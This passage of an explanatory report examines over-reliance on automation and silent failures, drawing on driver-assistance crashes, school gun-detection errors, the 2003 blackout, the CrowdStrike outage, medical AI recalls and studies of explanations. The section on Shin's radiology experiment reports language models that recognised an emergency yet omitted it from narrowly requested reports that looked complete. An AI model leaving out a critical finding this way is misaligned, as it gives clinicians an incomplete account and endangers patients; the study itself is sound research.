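From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary car at up to 62 mph, including at night. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph, they must brake, but the rule sets no minimum reduction in speed. Even partial braking could greatly reduce the risk of serious injury. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit at about 39 mph. In one analysis of rear-end crashes, hitting at 39 mph instead of 74 mph cut the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

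### How far over-reliance explains the crashes

The NTSB (2026) found that over-reliance on the automation contributed to both crashes, but this is hard to prove because nobody knows how the drivers would have behaved without it.

The evidence of complacency is stronger in the San Antonio crash. The driver had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, and he seemed to understand BlueCruise. He went back to the touchscreen within seconds of a warning. The NTSB concluded from this pattern that he had become complacent. But drivers look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too. The Volvo trial suggests that people do such things more with automation on, so the NTSB's explanation is plausible but not proven for this driver.

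The driver in the Philadelphia crash had so much alcohol in her blood that she might have hit the Elantra in any car. Investigators could not interview her or find out how well she knew BlueCruise. They inferred that she relied too much on the system from the earlier alert and from the way she apparently held her phone, which avoided further alerts. The report later states that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either crash, which is a stronger claim than the evidence about her supports.

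In every partial-automation crash it had previously investigated, the NTSB found that the driver was inattentive because of over-reliance on the automation. In a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, the driver was playing a game on his phone. The same mechanism appears across different cars and different kinds of monitoring. These cases do not establish that over-reliance causes most crashes with the automation on, because the NTSB investigates few road crashes and tends to choose those that raise a wider safety issue.

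### Fatal Tesla crashes and the meaning of "engaged"

Much more of the public record concerns Tesla. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 crash reports under NHTSA's reporting order for Level 2 systems, about 85% of all such reports. Ford filed 35, three of them about fatal crashes.

Those totals reflect how companies learn of crashes more than which cars are safer. About 83% of Tesla's reports began with data its cars had sent automatically, while Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Without the reports that began with automatic data, Tesla has roughly 415 and all the other manufacturers together have about 320, so Tesla's share falls from 85% to a little over half. The remaining gap could reflect the number of cars, how much their owners use the system, how well it works or how willing owners are to report a crash.

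Reports of fatal crashes were still emerging in late 2026. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe three more from the US, drawn from an ongoing investigation, in which Autopilot or Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system was reported as engaged. They also question how much the public can learn from partly redacted federal records. Regulators had already acted on Autopilot's safeguards, and in December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall 2 million vehicles to add new ones (Shepardson).

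NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had overridden Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB Investigators Confirm Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving System In Fatal Crash*). Describing such a system as "engaged" can therefore wrongly suggest that the car was driving and the person had stopped paying attention. A driver who overrides the automation takes over some of the control, perhaps by mistake. This failure differs from waiting for the car to act, and a better attention monitor might do nothing to prevent it.

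A system can remain on while the driver overrides part of it. If a driver using Ford's BlueCruise in hands-free mode presses the accelerator and passes 80 mph, the system stays on but changes to the mode that requires hands on the wheel. A database entry reading "engaged" would be accurate, even though the driver had chosen the speed.

NHTSA's reporting rule is broader still. It covers any crash in which the system was in use during the preceding 30 seconds, so it includes some crashes in which the driver had already taken over. To identify over-reliance, investigators also need to know how the driver was using the pedals and wheel and where they were looking.

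### A snack bag and a missed gun

Ford accepted that its cruise control would miss stopped cars in order to avoid false braking. Schools that use AI to look for guns on camera have reason to accept false alarms instead, because a missed gun could lead to deaths. These schools rely on people to catch the false alarms.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged a 16-year-old who was holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert said that its reviewers had looked at the image, thought the object resembled a gun and passed the image to the school district. The principal told families that the district's safety staff had then reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon.

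The principal did not realise that the alert had been cancelled, and she reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student, searched him and found no weapon.

Both the company and the school superintendent said the system had worked as intended by raising an alert for people to check. The software did do this, but the safeguard also depended on the people who reviewed the alert and passed on warnings and cancellations. Omnilert's reviewers made a commission error by endorsing a wrong alert. The district's staff corrected it, but the correction did not reach someone who had already received the warning. Training reviewers to be more sceptical might have prevented the first mistake. The second needed a simpler remedy, such as sending every cancellation to everyone who got the alert and having the police confirm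 an alert's status before they approach anyone.

The student who bore the consequences of this false alarm had no part in deciding to use the software. A teenager facing armed officers cannot safely correct their mistake, whereas a driver whose car brakes for a shadow sees the error at once and can press the accelerator.

Omnilert's software also missed a real gun. On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria and then himself. The school district said the software raised no alarm because the positions of the gunman and the cameras did not give it a clear enough view of the weapon. It later raised an alarm for the guns of responding officers. A more accurate model might not have helped, because no model can recognise an object that the camera does not show clearly. Staff who assume that no alert means no one is armed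 are relying on the camera positions as much as on the AI.

These two cases show a communication failure and a gap in camera coverage, but not how often either will occur. To estimate that, a school would need the number of alerts, the share that were false and the number of guns carried past the cameras. The last figure is the hardest to obtain, because a gun that nobody sees or fires leaves no record.

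### What missing data hides

The BlueCruise investigations nearly lacked their most important evidence. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff read the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company following a state police officer's request for help. The San Antonio car does not appear to have called the emergency services automatically. The Philadelphia car did call, but the data it sent did not include whether BlueCruise was on.

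Police had the wrecks but could not have established that the automation was on without Ford's help. Investigators needed Ford to decode the data, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the monitoring system. The surviving records were incomplete.

| Question | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the driver looking? | Recorded for the last 5 seconds | Recorded, but the software could not see the phone |
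| What did the car's sensors detect? | No record | Last 2 seconds only |
| What was ahead of the car? | No forward images | Images of 120 by 160 pixels, one a second |
| Was the speed-limiting cruise control on? | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The gaps limited what the investigators could conclude. In San Antonio, they know that the car did not request emergency braking, but the record that could have shown whether its sensors ever registered the Honda was blank. If the sensors did register it, a lower threshold for braking might have helped; otherwise, the car would have needed better sensors or software.

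US rules do not require cars to record whether partial automation was on. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, which in effect includes partial automation. NHTSA had planned to seek comments on adding such data to the US requirements but dropped the plan in 2025.

Crashes that manufacturers never learn about are a larger problem for calculating a crash rate. More than half of new cars from the main manufacturers in the 2023 model year could steer and control their own speed, yet nine companies each reported fewer than ten crashes in four and a half years. The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not reflect the full extent of such crashes. Dividing Ford's three reported fatal crashes by its 500 million hands-free miles could therefore give a rate that is far too low. It would also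 exclude the times when a driver looked away, the car failed to detect a hazard and nobody happened to be in the lane.

In 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes and to record whether the system was on, what alerts it gave and any faults. This would make the count of crashes more complete and each investigation more informative, but the number of miles driven with the system on would still be missing. The NTSB had asked NHTSA in 2017 to make manufacturers report that mileage. It closed that recommendation in 2026 as superseded, and its new recommendations do not include the request.

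## Faults in the software and equipment around the AI model

In the two BlueCruise crashes, most of the equipment worked as Ford intended. But an AI model depends on a lot of equipment that can break. A fault anywhere in it can stop an alert from reaching the person who needs it, and that person may see no sign that anything is wrong.

### Seven layers behind one alert

Suppose a car on a motorway is approaching a stopped lorry. For the driver to get a warning, the camera must capture the lorry, the wiring and chips must carry the image to the model, and the model must recognise a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to pass the alert threshold. The dashboard must then show or sound the warning. The car's operating system and internal network must be running throughout, and the latest update must not have broken anything.

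| Layer | Possible fault | Would the driver notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dirt or glare hides the lorry | Only if the car reports a blocked camera |
| Data feed | Images arrive late or not at all | Only if the software checks for missing data |
| Model | It mistakes the lorry for a bridge | No |
| Alert threshold | Too low or too high | Too low, yes, from false warnings; too high, no |
| Display | The screen goes blank or freezes | Blank, yes; frozen, perhaps not |
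| Operating system and network | The computer restarts | Usually, if a fault message appears |
| Updates | A new version changes any of the above | Seldom, unless it causes false warnings |

If each layer works 99.9% of the time and faults are independent, all seven work at the same time 0.999⁷, or 99.3%, of the time. A single layer would be down for about 9 hours a year and the whole chain for about 61. A layer counts as working here if it does its normal job, and a working model still misses some problems.

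The 99.9% figure also assumes that somebody notices faults quickly. A layer that breaks once a year works 99.9% of the time if staff find and repair the fault within nine hours. If the same fault stays hidden for a month, the layer works only 92% of the time and the chain about 91%. How long a silent failure goes unnoticed can matter far more than how often such failures happen.

### Sensors and data feeds

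Some cars detect whether the driver is holding the wheel by measuring the turning force on it. Ford recalled 1,013 Lincoln Nautilus SUVs because friction and imbalance in the steering could produce a force that the software mistook for the driver's hands, according to Kelley Blue Book. A driver who had let go might get no warning. Ford had already recalled these cars once to fix the missing warning, but they received the wrong software.

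A faulty data feed contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada (The Register, 2004). The Midwest grid's coordinator, MISO, used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements from across the grid into one consistent picture. Another program used that picture to work out which further failures would overload the system.

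The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, describes how MISO lost both tools for most of the afternoon. Shortly after noon, the estimator stopped producing valid results because it had the wrong status for a power line that was not yet linked to it for automatic updates. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had good results by 13:07. While working on the problem, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before he went to lunch.

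The first fault was obvious because the estimator could not find a solution, but the second gave no visible sign, and staff discovered it only at about 14:40. By then another line missing from the automatic feed had failed, and the estimator was again unable to find a solution. A MISO operator wrongly told the engineer that this line was in service, which caused further delay. The tools were fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the power failures began to cascade.

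### A model that reports only what it was asked about

Even with good data, the model can misclassify objects. In 2025 Rivian recalled 24,214 electric vehicles because their hands-free system could misidentify the vehicle ahead (Claims Journal, 2025). Rivian found the defect after one of its cars misclassified a slow vehicle and the driver failed to keep control.

General-purpose AI models can also recognise a danger and leave it out of their answers. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as air trapped in the chest collapsing a lung. Four models mentioned the emergency in almost every case when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% (GPT-4o) to 53% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

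Lack of ability cannot explain the omissions, because each model had reported the same emergencies when asked an open question. The models also completed the requested work-up in 91% of cases, so they would have scored highly on a test that graded only the work-up. A doctor would see a competent report with nothing obviously missing.

A request for a nodule work-up does not forbid mentioning a collapsing lung, and most doctors would want to be told, so the models were not simply following instructions when they left it out. Following instructions does explain the results in another part of the experiment, in which Shin told them to mention nothing but the nodule and all four left out every emergency. People make similar omissions. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla.

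More capable models did not reliably do better. In a smaller test of 24 cases, GPT-5 never mentioned the emergency in its usable answers to the narrower requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and kept doing so when told this would count as a failure. How a company trains its model to weigh instructions against safety may therefore matter more than the model's general ability.

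The cases were short texts built from templates, and AI models judged the answers, so the percentages may not apply to hospital scans. In a separate test, when GPT-4o was asked to count ribs in chest images, it never mentioned a yellow star that Shin had added. This test is closer to reading a scan, but the added object was a star rather than a sign of disease.

Shin also tested a remedy in which a second model reread each case and looked for anything critical that the first had left out. It restored all 24 omitted emergencies, though with so few cases the true recovery rate could be as low as about 86%. It raised 3 false alerts on 24 cases without an emergency. None of these alerts invented an emergency, but they would still take time to read. If one case in 100 contained an unexpected emergency, only about one in 13 of the second model's alerts would be real.

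### Thresholds that are too low get noticed

In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles because software in the front camera could make the car brake earlier than necessary to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Hyundai Recalling 421,000 US Vehicles Over Software Brake Issue* (2026). Consumer Reports mentions four crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended a Hyundai, and four injuries. The cars behaved as if the threshold for braking were set too low, although the fault may have been in an earlier layer of the system.

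Drivers complain when a car brakes for no reason, but they may blame themselves when it fails to brake for a real hazard. Complaints and recalls therefore probably overrepresent false alarms relative to missed hazards.

### A control room without alarms

One version of Tesla's software could leave the rear-view camera image blank for up to 11 seconds after the driver shifted into reverse, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed*. Tesla recalled 218,868 cars over the fault (Quartz, 2026). A blank screen is at least obvious, so the driver can wait or look over their shoulder.

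On the day of the 2003 blackout, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had no sign that their alarm software had failed. It stalled at about 14:14 while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The software was not AI, but the operators relied on it the way people rely on AI.

| Time | What happened | What the operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | No sign of a fault |
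| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that had briefly disconnected | They have no alarm for it and dismiss the report |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and a backup takes over the stalled software | The system pages IT staff, who do not tell them |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too | IT staff again do not tell them |
| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three high-voltage lines fail after touching trees | No alarms |
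| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, and its checks show everything running | The alarms are still frozen |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that the alarms are not working | They now know |
| About 16:06 | The cascade begins | |

Most of FirstEnergy's monitoring system was still collecting correct data. If the operators had known that the alarms had stopped working, they could have checked the screens themselves, though this would have been slow. While both servers were down, some screens took as long as 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Several paper charts kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, and investigators found no indication that anyone noticed.

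MISO, the neighbouring utility and a nuclear power plant all phoned the operators with evidence of trouble on the lines. The operators compared these reports with their own outdated information and discounted them, in effect giving more weight to the absence of alarms than to people who could see the faults.

The monitoring system had no alarm for a failure of its alarm software. A simple one would send a test signal through that software every minute and sound a separate buzzer if the signal did not come out. The test has to cover the whole path, because after the restart at 15:08 the server's own checks found every program running while the alarms were still frozen.

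*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the grid reliability organisation NERC, also blames the operators, who went more than 90 minutes without a new alarm before they suspected a fault. That was a long time for a busy afternoon, but people are bad at noticing that something is missing, and FirstEnergy could have automated that task.

The alarm failure was only one cause of the blackout. FirstEnergy had also let trees grow into its lines, and it did not routinely study what would happen if another line failed. FirstEnergy blamed a software bug for the alarm failure and installed fixes from the supplier, General Electric (CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*). Some estimates put the cost of the blackout at $6 billion or more (Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*).

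### One faulty file on 8.5 million computers

An AI aid also stops working if the computer it runs on stops. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a file of new detection rules to its Falcon software, which works deep inside the Windows operating system to detect attacks. One rule required Falcon to check the 21st item in a list of data, but Falcon had supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing item, Windows crashed.

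CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch got past several rounds of testing. In the test cases and in earlier rules, the entry for the 21st item was a wildcard, which matches any value, so Falcon never had to look up that item. The program that checked new rules before release was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 items. CrowdStrike also did not release files of this kind in stages, so it had no chance to see a small group of computers crash and stop the release before the file reached the rest.

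The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were less than 1% of the total, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported that some hospitals had little or no trouble, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. Some local emergency call centres were also down.

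Falcon contains AI models, but the faulty file was separate from them, so improving those models, or any medical AI on the same computers, would not have prevented the crash. Medical AI shares the operating system and security software with other programs on the computer, and a hospital may not think of them as part of its AI.

When a computer crashes, the failure is obvious to the person sitting in front of it, but a nurse in another room who is waiting for its alerts may not notice unless their own device shows that the connection is lost.

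### Updates that change accuracy

In October 2021 a Tesla software update made some cars brake unnecessarily. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, a break in communication inside the car's computer made the neural networks that process video run less consistently than expected. They could then calculate negative speeds for other vehicles, which set off false collision warnings and emergency braking.

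After drivers reported the problem, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it and switched off collision warnings and emergency braking in affected cars, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 U.S. Vehicles Over Software Communication Error* (2021). The company knew of no crashes or injuries. Tesla could respond quickly because the fault was easy to notice, with a chime and a message each time a car braked wrongly. If the same communication error had made cars fail to detect other vehicles, drivers would have had nothing to report until someone crashed.

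An update can also turn a safeguard off. Audi repaired some 2019 cars under one recall, then recalled them again in 2026 because a software error could leave the lane departure warning switched off. The notice, *Safety Recall NHTSA · 26V125000* (2026), warns that the driver might unknowingly rely on a system that was not working.

An AI's accuracy can change even when the AI itself doesn't, for example if a new scanner produces slightly smoother images. Suppose an AI gives each scan a score and flags those above a fixed threshold, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Suppose also that the scores of healthy women and of women with cancer follow bell curves of the same width, and that the new scanner lowers every score by half a standard deviation. The results for 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer, would be as follows.

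| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 90 | 78 |
| Cancers the AI misses | 10 | 22 |
| False alarms | 990 | About 370 |
| Alerts that are real | 1 in 12 | About 1 in 6 |

The AI now misses more than twice as many cancers, but the radiologists see fewer false alarms, and a higher share of the alerts are correct. They could easily conclude that the AI has improved and trust it more.

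A clinic could detect this particular change quickly by counting alerts. The AI flagged 10.8% of scans before the change and about 4.5% after it, so a clinic reading 500 scans a week would see its weekly alerts fall from about 54 to 22. But if a change lowered only the scores of women with cancer, the AI could miss the same 12 additional cancers while its total alerts fell by about 1%. To detect that, the clinic would need to rerun the AI on old scans with known diagnoses or wait for later diagnoses.

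Someone who gains access to the data or the updates could cause any of these faults deliberately, and could choose one that is silent and affects many sites. The general protections are to install only updates whose origin the system can verify, to limit connections to safety equipment, and to keep some measurements that do not pass through the same network. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) notes that nuclear plants have no direct connection between office systems and the systems that run the plant, but that a weak connection may exist.

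### When one fault disables the backup too

The 99.3% calculation assumed that the seven layers fail independently, but one fault can disable several at once. Such common-cause failures do not make a chain in which every layer must work less reliable on average. If all the faults happened at the same moments, the chain would work 99.9% of the time, because the periods of failure would overlap. Common-cause failures are harmful because they can disable a backup at the same time as the main system, which is when the backup is needed.

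If a control room has two servers, each down 0.1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both are down at once for about 32 seconds a year. If one fault in ten disables both, they are down together for about 53 minutes a year, roughly 100 times as long. FirstEnergy's backup server helped little because it took over the stalled alarm software and failed 13 minutes later.

In a single car, one software fault can disable several safety features at once. In 2026 Ford recalled about 250,000 SUVs because image-processing software could reset unexpectedly, which could disable collision assistance, lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring, according to Car Dealership Guy News. The same module also processes images for the rear-view camera, according to WardsAuto, so one reset could remove four protections that a driver might think of as separate.

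Engineers try to avoid this by making backups different from the main system. Bye writes that nuclear plants usually give a control program limited inputs and outputs, test it for that use, and rely on a separate safety system if it fails. An operator could then use AI without the plant's safety depending on it. But Bye also asks whether AI will bring common-cause failures that nobody has thought of, and whether systems that appear separate have hidden links.

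The person using the aid is meant to be a different kind of backup, because a bug that stops the software doesn't stop the person. But a silent failure can still weaken the person's checking. Suppose the AI in the mammography example stopped detecting cancers but still seemed to be running. A radiologist who knew this would work as if alone and miss 20.9% of cancers. A radiologist who didn't know could miss more, because they would take every unmarked scan as reassurance.

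In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the miss rate for unmarked cancers rose from 29% to 61%. If the miss rate for all cancers rose in the same proportion, the radiologist would miss about 44% of them during the failure, more than twice as many as with no AI. The only difference between the two cases is whether the radiologist knows that the AI has failed.

The estimate assumes the failure stays hidden. If an AI that normally marks many scans suddenly marked none, a radiologist would probably notice within a day. A partial failure, or one that still produced plausible scores, could last much longer. In either case, the radiologist is no longer an independent check, because the fault that disables the AI also gives them a reason to look less carefully.

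### Recalls and injury reports for medical AI

Recall records for medical devices give some idea of how often such faults happen. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) against the agency's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function.

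These numbers do not measure how often the AI itself failed. A device's sensors or ordinary software can cause a measurement error, and 27 of the recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards. One fault can also count several times if it affects several devices. But Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so the data may omit some faults that manufacturers corrected.

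About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for all devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may have more early faults, since most reach the market without prospective testing on patients. But the proportion may also be high because many of the devices are new, and one cleared two years ago cannot yet have been recalled in its fifth year. The share of AI devices recalled is a better guide. Within one year, 3.4% had a first recall, and within five years, 8.2% did.

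Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors including year of clearance and medical specialty. Validation may catch faults before sale, or companies that validate their devices may be more careful in general.

Reports of injuries are harder to interpret than recalls. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The device had been on the market for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021, and in that time the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

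Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery and are suing, alleging that the AI contributed.

No court or regulator has established that the AI caused any of these injuries. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims. The FDA warns that its reports may be incomplete, may describe the same event more than once and cannot establish a cause on their own. TruDi's owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury.

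The rise in reports is still large, from fewer than three a year to about 25. A roughly ninefold increase in the use of TruDi could explain it, and so could a greater willingness to report problems after the AI was announced. The FDA's reports do not include the number of operations in each period, which would help show whether use grew that much.

The fault may also lie outside the AI, which, according to the company's description, identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. An error in an instrument's position could instead come from the tracking equipment or from a poor match between the patient's head and the scan. Investigators would need the system's recordings from each operation to tell these causes apart.

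A similar question arose over Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors, which at least 16 reports said had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal event, and that some of the others came from problems with displaying the data. This is the company's own account, and it declined to explain every case in full. A display fault can keep a doctor from seeing an abnormal rhythm just as a missed detection can.

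### Repairing every copy at once

Any assessment of software faults has to weigh them against the human faults that software removes. Several of the failures in August 2003 were simple lapses, in which an analyst forgot to turn a program back on, an operator gave the wrong status for a line, and IT staff did not tell the control room about the servers. Software could have restarted the program automatically, read the line's status directly and paged the operators as well as the IT staff. None of these remedies requires AI, and each would work the same way on every shift.

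Software is also much easier to correct than people. When Rivian announced its recall, more than 99% of the affected vehicles had already received the corrected software over the internet, according to CBT News. Training is unlikely to reach as large a share of drivers, and those it reaches may not change how they behave. AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* counted 39 US software recalls in the first three months of 2026 and found that 82% of the vehicles involved could be repaired remotely.

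This argument is strong when somebody detects the fault, but even then the repair can fail or introduce a new fault. Five of those 39 recalls were for defects that an earlier repair had failed to fix. Volvo's remote repair for a rear-view camera recall introduced a brake defect that led to another recall (NHTSA), and the brake defect was more dangerous than the camera fault.

Remote repair also requires a computer that can start. Many of the machines that crashed in July 2024 were stuck restarting, so hospital staff had to restore systems by hand. Even so, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online ten days later.

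CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, beginning with a small group of computers. If it had stopped the faulty file after a first stage covering 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. At each stage, the company checks for problems such as crashes, surges in false positives and slow performance. An update that made a medical AI miss more cancers might cause none of these, and could pass through every stage before anyone measured the drop in detection.

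## Tests of ways to keep people checking

If a faulty update gets past the manufacturer, the person using the aid may be the only one left to notice. Researchers have tried several ways to keep that person checking. A method is useful only if it helps people reject more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting many of its right ones, and takes no more time than the job allows.

### Showing the AI's reasons

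An explanation is supposed to give the user something to check. A heatmap, for example, colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the AI. If the colour falls on healthy tissue, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the AI's conclusion.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test of heatmaps that Pesapane led with six breast radiologists. The radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI's suspicion category, and finally with the category and a heatmap, with at least a month between rounds. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the recommendation appeared before the radiologists made their own decision, they followed 36.1% of the altered ones without a heatmap and 17.8% with one. For the least experienced readers, the rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced still went wrong in about one altered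 case in six.

There were only two readers at each level of experience, so the fall among the juniors is a difference of 13 decisions out of 60. The readers also saw the heatmaps last, after a full round of practice with the AI. A more serious doubt is that if the researchers changed the recommendation in the altered cases but left the model's original heatmap, the two may not have matched, and any mismatch would have warned the reader. When a model really mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour, its heatmap will highlight the shadow, so the reader gets no such warning. In a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

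Language models can give written explanations of their advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each received 20 real cases. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The ranges in the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

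| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Doctors' gain over no AI | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

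Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Doctors followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when it came with reasoning as when it came with almost nothing else. Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 got one more case in 20 right when asked to reason. An analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured reasoning, but reasoning had no significant advantage on the cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

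The result for the ranked list is the more surprising one, because a list of alternatives seems likely to encourage doctors to think. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. The ranked list was also the longest format, averaging 209 words compared with 63 for the plain diagnosis.

Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), had online workers judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answer law-school admission questions, with about 100 people in each condition. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words explaining the answer reached 88%. Explanations made people more likely to accept the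 AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure of its own. People then agreed with those answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Expertise may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a 2026 experiment with nearly 800 people in which fluent explanations of skin diagnoses made laypeople trust the AI whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training. Laypeople lack the knowledge of moles that a dermatologist can use to check an explanation, so they can judge only whether it sounds sensible.

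None of this helps much with omission errors, because when the AI marks nothing, it usually has nothing to explain. A related approach, selective prediction, has the AI withhold its answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased false negatives, or missed conditions. Doctors may have read a withheld answer as a sign that there was nothing to find.

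### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who form their own opinion before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other ways of making people think first. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

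| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, these participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three methods of making people think first did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over making them wait 30 seconds.

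Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies a loss elsewhere. A rough calculation from the table suggests that people made to think first were right on about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion at once. If that difference is real, making people think first raises overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong fairly often, and would have lowered it with an AI that was wrong one time in 20.

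Tests with doctors have found less benefit from deciding first. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists who gave their own reading before seeing the AI's still switched to the altered recommendation in 33.9% of cases, compared with 36.1% when the AI's reading came first, a difference of four decisions in 180.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared seeing the AI's opinion first with answering first. The trial involved 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss its differences with them. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Doctors who answered first and followed the instructions took about a minute and a half longer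 per case, which otherwise took roughly ten and a half minutes.

The AI alone scored close to 90%, so deferring to it was usually a good policy in this trial. The researchers did not plant wrong advice, so they could not measure how well either order protects against it. When the doctor went first, seeing the AI's answer raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

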